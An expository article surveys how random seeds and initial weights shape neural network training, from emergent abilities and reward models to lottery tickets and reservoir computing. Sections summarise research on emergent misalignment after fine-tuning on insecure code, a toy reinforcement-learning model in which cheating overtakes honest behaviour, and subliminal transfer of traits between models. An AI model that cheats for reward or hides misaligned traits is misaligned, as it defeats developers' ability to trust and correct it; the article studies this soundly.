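Some abilities of language models appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that such an ability really is present in some runs and absent from others, and that the probability of acquiring it changes gradually with size. Other researchers have argued that a model has to reach a certain size to learn the ability, or that the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer.

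To test this, they trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to add numbers, using 200 seeds at every size. The training sums were up to 35 digits long and the test sums were 40 digits long, so a model had to learn a procedure that works on longer sums than it had seen. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, runs that mostly failed and runs that mostly succeeded. The most common result jumped at a certain size, whereas the mean rose more smoothly. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

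A small example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose that successful runs get 90% of sums right and failed runs get 5%. At some model size, 40% of runs succeed, so the mean accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 39\%.$$

No run is close to the mean of 39%. If 60% of runs succeed with a slightly larger model, the mean rises to 56%, which is also far from any actual run, while the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ chance of seeing a sudden breakthrough, a $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ chance of seeing a collapse, and a 48% chance of seeing no effect of size, although the underlying change is a gradual rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%.

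The mean can fall while the successful runs improve. For example, if accuracy in successful runs rises from 80% to 95% as models get larger, but the share of runs that succeed drops from 90% to 60% and failed runs stay at 5% accuracy, the mean drops from 72.5% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in another task, counting from one number to another, for which they trained 250 models at each size. As the models got wider, the average accuracy first fell and then rose, but the average among successful runs rose throughout.

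Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the highest loss on any single digit or other token, a measure that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The results still formed two clusters, so the clusters do not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive. For a more realistic test, researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced only its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times, each time continuing training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing, or better.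 With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored at about that level or above. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached it consistently with only 10%. The ordinary training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so they did not reveal the split in exam scores.

This experiment was very different from training a frontier model 80 times. Most of the weights were the same in every run, and the split was largely about the answer format. The split also seems to disappear with more data or a larger model, which gives some reason to hope that large models acquire common abilities reliably.

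The result was less encouraging when the data allowed two good solutions. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, a long-standing test of grammar. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is the "does" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, fits every question example in the training set but fails on this sentence. Other sentences in the training set could favour either rule. Larger networks were more consistent within a run, but the differences between runs were more extreme. With three layers, most networks scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs learned the correct rule and scored 100%, but some learned the simpler one and scored 0%.

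### Reward models with different tastes

Similar differences occur in reward models, which developers use to make language models more helpful or accurate. A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and gives the answer a score $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, and its training assumes that the probability of preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}.$$

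This formula uses only differences between scores, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. That ambiguity is harmless when comparing answers from the same model, and a small penalty removes it. Errors on unusual answers are a bigger problem. Developers select or train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and these may be quite unlike the answers that people compared.

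Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, each with a different random seed, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They turned each version into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored its choice with the others. The others gave that answer a lower score than the model that picked it did, especially if they came from a different pretraining seed. In two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

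Some of these different picks may be between answers that are almost equally good. The reinforcement learning results are harder to explain this way. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score highly on one reward model, the different reward models' rankings of its answers increasingly diverged. They diverged most when the language model was allowed to move far from its starting point, and they differed more between reward models with different pretraining seeds. As with Pythia, the pretraining seed affected both the starting weights and the training text, so either could be the cause.

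Averaging the scores of several reward models, or combining them more cautiously, improved the language models trained with them. This worked best when the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. But it could not correct mistakes that all the reward models shared, because varying the seed only helps with errors that differ between seeds. For instance, summaries became too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality.

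### Emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 on code with security holes, and the models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code appeared in an educational setting. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

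*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) directly measures how much this depends on the seed, though on a small scale. It covers 12 open models, 11 of them fine-tuned with two seeds each. It measures the effect as the alignment score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code left the model less aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 and 4.42 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) showed a clear effect with both seeds. Three models were inconsistent, and the other seven did not show the effect.

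In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the inconsistent cases, the effect was 0.99 points with one seed (p = 0.051) and 2.06 with the other (p < 0.001). Only the second is statistically significant, but the first narrowly missed the threshold, and both effects are in the same direction. Across the 11 models with two seeds, the median gap between seeds was 0.66 points. Some of that gap is evaluation noise, but two seeds are too few to separate the noise from real differences between runs. A one-point effect from a single run is therefore weak evidence for or against a real one.

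Small changes to the data may matter as much as the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect disappeared once the researchers removed superficial differences between the datasets while keeping their meaning. The models could then go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

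Some evidence also suggests that the outcome is less arbitrary than this makes it sound. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that varying the learning-rate schedule to reach different solutions produced no strong run that was better aligned at an equal or lower training loss. The model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could also predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If these results hold up, much of the outcome depends on the starting model, and the fine-tuning seed adds variation around it.

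### How early exploration can lock in a behaviour

Reinforcement learning adds another way for runs to come to behave differently. The model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned a high reward, so it learns only from behaviour it already shows at least occasionally. Here, "initialisation" means the trained checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts, not a set of random weights.

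Geodesic, a group that works on AI alignment, explored the consequences in 2026 with a toy model. The model chooses action $i$ with probability $p_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$ and receives reward $r_i$. Following the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ changes the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

An action gains more if its reward is further above average, but also if the model already chooses it more often. If two actions have the same reward, the logarithm of their probability ratio, $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, changes at the rate $(p_1 - p_2)(r_1 - \bar r)$. As long as some other action does worse, this rate is positive whenever $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, so the more common action pulls further ahead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) had already proved this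 result.

The effect can be large. Suppose that two actions solve a task and earn a reward of 1, and the model initially chooses the first 20% of the time and the second 10%. The remaining 70% of its attempts fail and earn nothing. Under the equation above, $e^{-\theta_1} - e^{-\theta_2}$ and the sum of the three parameters both stay constant, so we can calculate how the probabilities change during training. By the time the failure rate has dropped to 1%, the model chooses the first action 92.5% of the time and the second only 6.5%. Training has increased the ratio between them from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both actions earn the same reward.

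Real training adds randomness because it estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. Suppose both successful actions start at 10% and the model makes eight attempts before its first update. The chance that exactly one of the two successful actions appears is $2(0.9^8 - 0.8^8)$, or about 53%. That action then becomes more likely, appears more often in the next batch, and may eventually dominate. With 64 attempts, the chance is only about 0.2%. Larger batches and smaller steps also reduced the differences between runs from the same starting point in Geodesic's simulations.

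A head start for one behaviour can also delay another that earns more reward. Geodesic consider a model that can either do a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the full reward. If the model initially takes the honest approach 20% of the time and cheats 5% of the time, the average reward is 0.21. Honest behaviour then gains at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.59 = 0.118$ and cheating at only $0.05 \times 0.79 \approx 0.040$. But once the model is almost always honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honesty has almost no advantage left, while cheating still earns about 0.2 more than average. With enough training, cheating takes over, and a good starting checkpoint can only delay this, at least when sampling noise is ignored.

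Geodesic also apply the same mathematics to motives. Suppose one model solves coding tasks because it wants to help and another because it wants a high score. If they behave identically in training, both motives earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start will grow faster. This is another case of underspecification, but here the starting checkpoint and chance early in training determine which solution is learned.

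Barzdukas and colleagues ran the closest experiment on a language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, repeated with five seeds, made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the model could still have answered the latter as Bob.

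This shows that reinforcement learning can select one existing pattern of behaviour, along with that pattern's habits in other situations. It doesn't test whether training locks in one of several equally rewarded actions, because only Alice earned rewards. Geodesic stress that their toy model proves nothing about large language models. The model has three actions and a single task, and the results may depend on how it represents probabilities.

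In recent experiments, reinforcement learning narrowed early around what the starting model could already do. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B began with a few successes concentrated on a few mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed towards those problems. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a maze task in which standard methods lost most of their variety within a few hundred steps, and the model's paths stayed close to their original length. This happened from all four starting checkpoints whose training curves the paper shows. A method designed to keep exploring found steadily longer paths, so the narrowing depends on the algorithm as well as the checkpoint. Both experiments concern ability, and neither shows how often repeated runs from one checkpoint end up with different habits.

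### What a single run cannot show

Developers of frontier models typically have one finished pretraining run to examine. They can learn how that model behaves on any test they give it without training a second one. But *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing alone cannot give sufficient assurance of safety, because models with equal performance may compute their answers in different ways and so behave differently in situations that nobody tested.

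We also learn little about a training procedure by testing one model it produced. Suppose a share $q$ of runs produce a model with a serious fault, and our tests always detect it. A single run passes with probability $1-q$, so at the usual 5% significance level, one good run only rules out values of $q$ above 95%. Five good runs rule out values above 45%, and we would need 59 to rule out values above 5%. Without repeated runs, a developer can't tell whether good behaviour came from the training method or from luck, or whether the next model trained the same way will also behave well.

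Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* shows that it is possible even for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. But both of the DeepSeek runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot reveal differences that arise in pretraining. Pretraining clearly affected BERT's stereotypes and the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the pretraining of their largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

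## Do the initial weights decide the outcome?

Two runs that start from different random weights produce different networks, but this doesn't prove that the starting weights are responsible, because training might amplify any small disturbance, whatever its source. Summers and Dinneen tested this by changing a starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent.

Two 14-layer image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with identical shuffling, augmentation and arithmetic. Their initial weights differed by a single bit in one first-layer weight, a change as small as the step from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but both were about 90% accurate by the end of training. In 100 runs that each changed one randomly chosen weight by one bit, pairs of trained networks disagreed on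 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The corresponding figures for a small language model were 17.7% and 17.4%.

Jordan's networks were just as sensitive to small changes. Multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 led networks to disagree on 5.14% of test images after 128 epochs, close to the 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of examples, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

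In short training, fixing some sources of randomness reduces the total variation in accuracy, as it would if each source contributed its own share. In long training, any one source is enough to produce all the variation. When Jordan trained for 4 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.38 points with only the starting weights varied, and 0.45 with data order and augmentation varied too. After 64 epochs, the two figures were 0.158 and 0.160. The fact that one source is enough in long training may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source matters most. Jordan cites two that found a larger effect from the starting weights than from data order (one of them used a learning rate below the best value) and another that found the opposite.

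Some models are much less sensitive. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in the initial weights of a linear model, its weights stayed extremely close to those of the original throughout training, and no test prediction changed. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, models that initially differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images, about half the 0.56% found when all sources of randomness varied together.

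### When the outcome settles

Kwok and colleagues show how this sensitivity changes during training. They disturb one of two copies of a network, then finish training both with identical noise. They vary when the disturbance happens and its size $\sigma$, where $\sigma = 1$ means as large as the random initial weights. The disturbance is either an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to size $\sigma$, or a set of random numbers drawn like the initial weights.

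In ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, disturbances of 0.01% of the initial scale at the very start of training led to large loss barriers between copies of the network. Even changing a single weight was enough. The direction of the disturbance made little difference at this stage. Halfway through training, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the initial scale to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, although the same reordering algorithm has somewhat lowered barriers between networks trained from unrelated initialisations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions.

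They call this the butterfly effect, after the image from chaos theory, but the comparison only goes so far. If training behaved like a simple unstable system, a disturbance of size $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$ would grow as

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\, e^{\lambda t}$$

for some rate $\lambda$. A disturbance 100 times smaller would then need an extra $\ln(100)/\lambda \approx 4.6/\lambda$ steps to reach the same size. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for different sizes of disturbance were almost indistinguishable. Training is "chaotic" in the sense that tiny changes at the start have large effects. But there is no known growth rate from which one could calculate how long a forecast stays accurate, and the mechanism behind the divergence is still unclear.

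In an older experiment, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights but with different data orders and augmentations. They measured the barrier between the trained copies in error rate instead of loss, and called the network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points. Only their smallest network, an MNIST classifier called LeNet, was stable from the start. In all the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The initial weights alone therefore do not determine which connected region of low error these networks reach.

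Frankle and colleagues found that networks became stable early in training, when they made the copies after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it took 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. Copies made later also had less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. But instability fell in the same way when they gave each CIFAR-10 copy a full-length training run, regardless of when it was made.

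Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the noise vary, and the spread in final accuracy was nearly as large as if it had varied from the beginning. This is compatible with the previous result because the two studies measure different things. Networks in the same low-error region can still give different answers to individual questions, and the region can settle long before those answers do. Jordan found that the later he altered a weight, the less the finished networks disagreed, so individual answers also settle, but more gradually.

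### Pretrained starting points

The sensitivity also depends on the kind of starting point. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. They also found that a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable than one trained in the reverse order.

More pretraining didn't always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. In two of the language tasks, both about whether one text supports another, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. OLMo, a more recent language model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle.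 Starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee that fine-tuning will lead to the same kind of solution, as McCoy and colleagues showed with their 100 BERTs.

Training was also more stable when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start, the batches were larger, or the network was wider and shallower. Kwok and colleagues combined the wide network with the slower rise in learning rate and got lower barriers than with either alone, but some instability remained. Two common techniques made training less stable: Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

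### How the initialisation scale loses its effect

The same two techniques have almost the opposite effect on how much the initialisation scale matters. Das and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 26.5 points between initialisation scales under plain SGD with a low learning rate. With the same learning rate and batch size, the gap was only 4.3 points under Adam and 4.0 under Muon, a newer optimiser. Under the well-tuned recipe, which used momentum, weight decay, augmentation and a learning rate 100 times higher, SGD reached 94.2% at every scale, the highest accuracy in the study.

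The large gap under plain SGD did not come from a failure to learn the training examples. Networks at all 25 scales got at least 99.5% of them right, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged.

Das and colleagues explain this with a network that has just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $abx$. Its loss is $(abx-y)^2$. If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ at exactly the same rate, so the difference

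$$D = a^2 - b^2$$

never changes. Suppose the only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$, so that any weights with $ab=1$ fit it. A run that starts at $a=2$, $b=0$ ends near $a=2.06$, $b=0.49$, while one that starts at $a=0.2$, $b=0$ ends near $a=1.01$, $b=0.99$. Both have learned the same function, but the final weights still reflect the size of the starting weights. In a larger network, many different functions fit the training data, so a leftover like this can affect the answers to new questions.

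Real steps have a finite size $\eta$. With $g = 2x(abx-y)$, one step of gradient descent turns $D$ into

$$D\,(1-\eta^2 g^2).$$

The leftover therefore shrinks, but very slowly if the learning rate is low: with $\eta = 0.001$ and $g = 1$, it loses one part in a million per step. The contribution of batch noise to this shrinkage is inversely proportional to the batch size $B$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ works faster, because it shrinks $D$ in proportion to $\lambda\eta$ at each step. Adam rescales the gradients of $a$ and $b$ separately, so their effects on $D$ no longer cancel, and $D$ can change in proportion to $\eta$. Adding up these effects over a whole run gives three "forgetting times":

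$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{Adam}} = \sum_k \eta_k.$$

The effect of the initialisation scale should fade once the relevant sum reaches about one. The table compares these sums with the remaining accuracy gaps. The sums do not account for the gradual lowering of the learning rate.

| Training with SGD | Relevant sum | Gap between scales (points) |
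|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001, batch 128, 300 epochs | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | 0.012 | about 26 |
| Learning rate 0.01, batch 16 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| Learning rate 0.01, batch 128, weight decay 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| Learning rate 0.01, batch 128, weight decay 0.005 | 4.7 | below 1 |

This explains why longer training didn't help. Even after 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate, the sum is only about 0.01. For Adam at the same rate with batches of 128, it is about 94 after 300 epochs. The sum matches the gap only roughly, since two settings with a sum of 4.7 have quite different gaps. Das and colleagues present the formulas as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about deep networks, and they tested only one family of image networks on CIFAR-10.

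Initialisation memory averages out the effect of an individual draw. Jordan's results suggest that this effect does not fade as the effect of scale does, at least in individual answers. His networks also have nine layers, use the same momentum and weight decay as the well-tuned recipe, and reach almost the same accuracy, yet changing one starting weight altered about 5% of their answers. A recipe can therefore remove the effect of scale on accuracy while remaining extremely sensitive to the draw. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay reduce stability, which hints at a trade-off, although the two studies used different networks and settings.

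### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, suggests that the particular draw of starting weights has lasting importance, even if a tiny change to them has the same effect as replacing them all. It holds that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can reach the accuracy of the whole network when trained alone from its original starting weights.

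To find such a "winning ticket", researchers train the full network, remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. Repeating this leaves a small set of connections. To test whether the original starting values mattered, they keep these connections but train them from new random weights. The table shows test accuracies, in percent, from Frankle and colleagues, who pruned the ImageNet network in a single round to save compute.

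| Network | Full network | Subnetwork, original weights | Same connections, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20, standard learning rate | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

Starting from the original weights raised the accuracy of a subnetwork with 8.6% of ResNet-20's connections by 4.3 points when the learning rate was low. It gave no improvement at the standard learning rate, which makes the full network more accurate.

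Frankle and colleagues found that these small subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable to training noise. A subnetwork was less accurate when different data orders led it to unconnected regions. Resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training, instead of their random starting values, allowed subnetworks of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 to reach the full network's accuracy. But those early weights already contain information from the data, so this success doesn't show that the random draw alone was special. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that two solutions from the same start share a winning ticket if no barrier separates them.

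In the settings where the method works, each draw of initial weights seems to have its own winning ticket, so the word "lottery" may also give the wrong impression that only a few draws are lucky. Frankle and colleagues repeated each experiment with three draws, and the accuracies had a standard deviation below 0.2 points. A ticket's performance depends on the fit between the draw and the connections that training selected for it.

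### Subliminal learning

The initial weights matter in a different way when one network learns from another. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which two MNIST digit classifiers start from the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The first network, the teacher, learns to classify digits in the ordinary way, and its training doesn't reward any particular value of the auxiliary outputs. The second, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, and its training includes no digits or labels.

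*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that such a student, trained on only three auxiliary outputs, got more than half of the MNIST test images right, when one would expect it to do no better than chance (10%). Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose a shared weight $w$ feeds a useful output, $z = wx$, and an auxiliary output, $h = 0.5wx$. Teacher and student both start with $w = 1$. Training raises the teacher's $w$ to 1.2, so for an input of 1 its auxiliary output rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the student matches this by changing $w$, its $w$ also rises to 1.2, and its useful output improves as the teacher's did. For a student from a different draw, with useful output $z = -wx$, matching the auxiliary output still raises $w$ but moves the useful output in the wrong direction.

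The general argument assumes that the teacher takes a single small gradient step. Let $L$ be the loss on the digit task, $\theta_0$ the shared starting weights and $J$ the table of slopes of the auxiliary outputs at $\theta_0$ for some input. The teacher's step is $\delta = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$, which changes its auxiliary outputs by about $J\delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes a gradient step of its own to reduce half the squared difference between its auxiliary outputs and the teacher's. This moves its weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$ and changes its loss on digits by about

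$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big) = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so under this approximation the student's step either lowers its loss on digits or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any input given to the two networks, even pure noise. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for networks whose two sets of outputs share every layer except the last.

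The proof relies on the shared start because both networks must have the same slopes. A student from another draw has different slopes, and its auxiliary outputs differ from the teacher's mostly because their starting weights are unrelated, so its update could raise or lower its loss on digits. In their experiments, Li and colleagues found that transfer required shared starting weights. It also depended on the number of auxiliary outputs, and noise worked better than structured images.

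The guarantee covers only one small step and gives only a direction. Real training takes many steps, during which the slopes change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore measured whether the student's updates kept pointing in a useful direction in the digit experiment. The alignment was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it helped cause what the student learned. When Li and colleagues extend their analysis to a teacher that takes many steps, the helpful term remains but other terms appear, so the simple guarantee no longer holds.

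### The language-model version

Subliminal learning became widely known through Cloud and colleagues' experiment with language models. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them also tends to name cats as its favourite animal. The teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, so even a robust effect would show that shared trained weights matter, not that random initialisation does.

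*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests why the teacher and student would need to start from the same weights. If the link between liking cats and choosing certain numbers is an arbitrary product of the weights, training another model on similar data will not reliably recreate it. The student can then acquire the trait from the numbers only if it has the same link.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, challenge how general the effect is. They tested open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how complex the change to the model can be. The student picked up the trait most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights. When the trait was a preference for wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning, 50.4%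 after fine-tuning at rank 32, and 10.3% after fine-tuning at rank 512.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% came from a test with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that had also appeared during fine-tuning. Without it, the same model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. The random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used for fine-tuning.

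These results suggest that subliminal learning does not reliably pass traits between open language models. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The results don't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns a teacher whose weights a gradient step has changed, and the teacher in Nief and colleagues' experiments got its trait from a prompt.

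The digit experiment is unaffected, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that it works with ordinary SGD on all the weights. The paper attributes the language-model effect to the student learning a fixed shift in its internal activity. But a digit student that could learn only such shifts stayed near 10% accuracy, so the two effects probably have different mechanisms.

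### Dependence without predictability

The outcome of training can depend on the exact initial weights even when knowing them alone is almost no help in predicting it. Whether the total of two dice is odd or even depends on both dice in this way. Changing either die from a three to a four always changes the answer, but someone who sees only one die still has to guess. The initial weights and the training noise seem to combine similarly.

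Disagreement rates can show how closely real training resembles this. Take a yes-or-no question, and let $q(\theta_0)$ be the share of runs from the start $\theta_0$ that answer yes under different training noise. Two runs from the same start disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Averaged over starts, this equals

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] = 2\bar q(1-\bar q) - 2\,\text{Var}(q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$. Two runs from different starts disagree with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$. So if the start shifts the odds of an answer, runs that share a start must disagree less often. The share of the variation in answers that one could predict from the start is

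$$1 - \frac{\text{disagreement with the same start}}{\text{disagreement with different starts}}.$$

The formula also works for more than two classes. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with the same starting weights but different data orders disagreed on 10.6% of images, compared with 10.7% when everything varied. The predictable share is therefore about 1%, which is within rounding error. They fixed one set of starting weights, so the estimate assumes that set was typical.

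Suppose a forecaster also knows all the training noise, but knows one of the starting weights only to within 0.1%. Jordan's single-weight test creates an error of this size by multiplying one weight by 1.001. The same calculation gives $1 - 5.14/5.19$, again about 1%. So no method that works from a slightly imprecise copy of the starting weights could predict which images a particular CIFAR-10 network will get wrong much better than a method that only knows which images are hard for all runs.

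The predictable share of the variation is larger where training is less sensitive to small changes. In Jordan's short runs, networks that differed in one weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds, so 12 to 18% of the variation was predictable in this sense. The figure is 46% for Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks, and a linear model is almost completely predictable. The clearest evidence that a particular draw matters also comes from less sensitive settings. Winning tickets at initialisation appear on MNIST or with gentler training, and subliminal learning from a shared random draw appears in a small MNIST classifier.

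## How does reservoir computing make random weights tractable?

Reservoir computing trains only the output layer of a random recurrent network, so the loss has a single minimum, as it does for a regularised linear model. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and each neuron receives the network's previous activity along with the new input. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, trace the idea to Herbert Jaeger, who observed in 2001 that the activity of some recurrent networks is an "echo" of their past inputs. Jaeger called his method the echo state network. Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram independently introduced a similar method in 2002, the liquid state machine, which uses neurons that send brief spikes. Because nothing inside the random network, or reservoir, needs adjusting, it can be a physical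 system instead of a program, and researchers have built reservoirs from optical circuits and soft robots.

### One regression per draw

An echo state network with $N$ neurons has a state $x(t)$, the list of their activities at step $t$. Martinuzzi (2025), in *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, writes its update as

$$x(t) = \tanh\big(W_{\text{in}}\,u(t) + W x(t-1) + b\big)$$

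where $u(t)$ is the input, $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights from the inputs to the neurons, $W$ holds the weights between neurons, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The function tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Martinuzzi's random reservoirs have 300 neurons and three inputs. The input weights are random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. Most of the internal weights are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1, which he then rescales together.

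The readout computes the answer as $\hat y(t) = W_{\text{out}}\,x(t)$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the only thing that training determines. One runs the reservoir on the training inputs, records its states, and looks for the readout that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert y(t) - W_{\text{out}}\,x(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert_F^2$$

where $y(t)$ is the correct answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression. If the columns of $X$ are the recorded states and the columns of $Y$ are the correct answers, setting the gradient to zero gives

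$$W_{\text{out}} = Y X^\top\big(XX^\top + \beta I\big)^{-1}.$$

The penalty ensures that there is only one solution. For any nonzero vector $v$,

$$v^\top(XX^\top + \beta I)\,v = \lVert X^\top v\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert v\rVert^2 > 0,$$

so the matrix always has an inverse and the loss is a bowl with one lowest point. Without the penalty, several readouts could be equally good. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the best readout needs a total weight of 1 on them. Weights of 1 and 0 would fit as well as 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. The penalty singles out 0.5 and 0.5, which have the smallest sum of squares.

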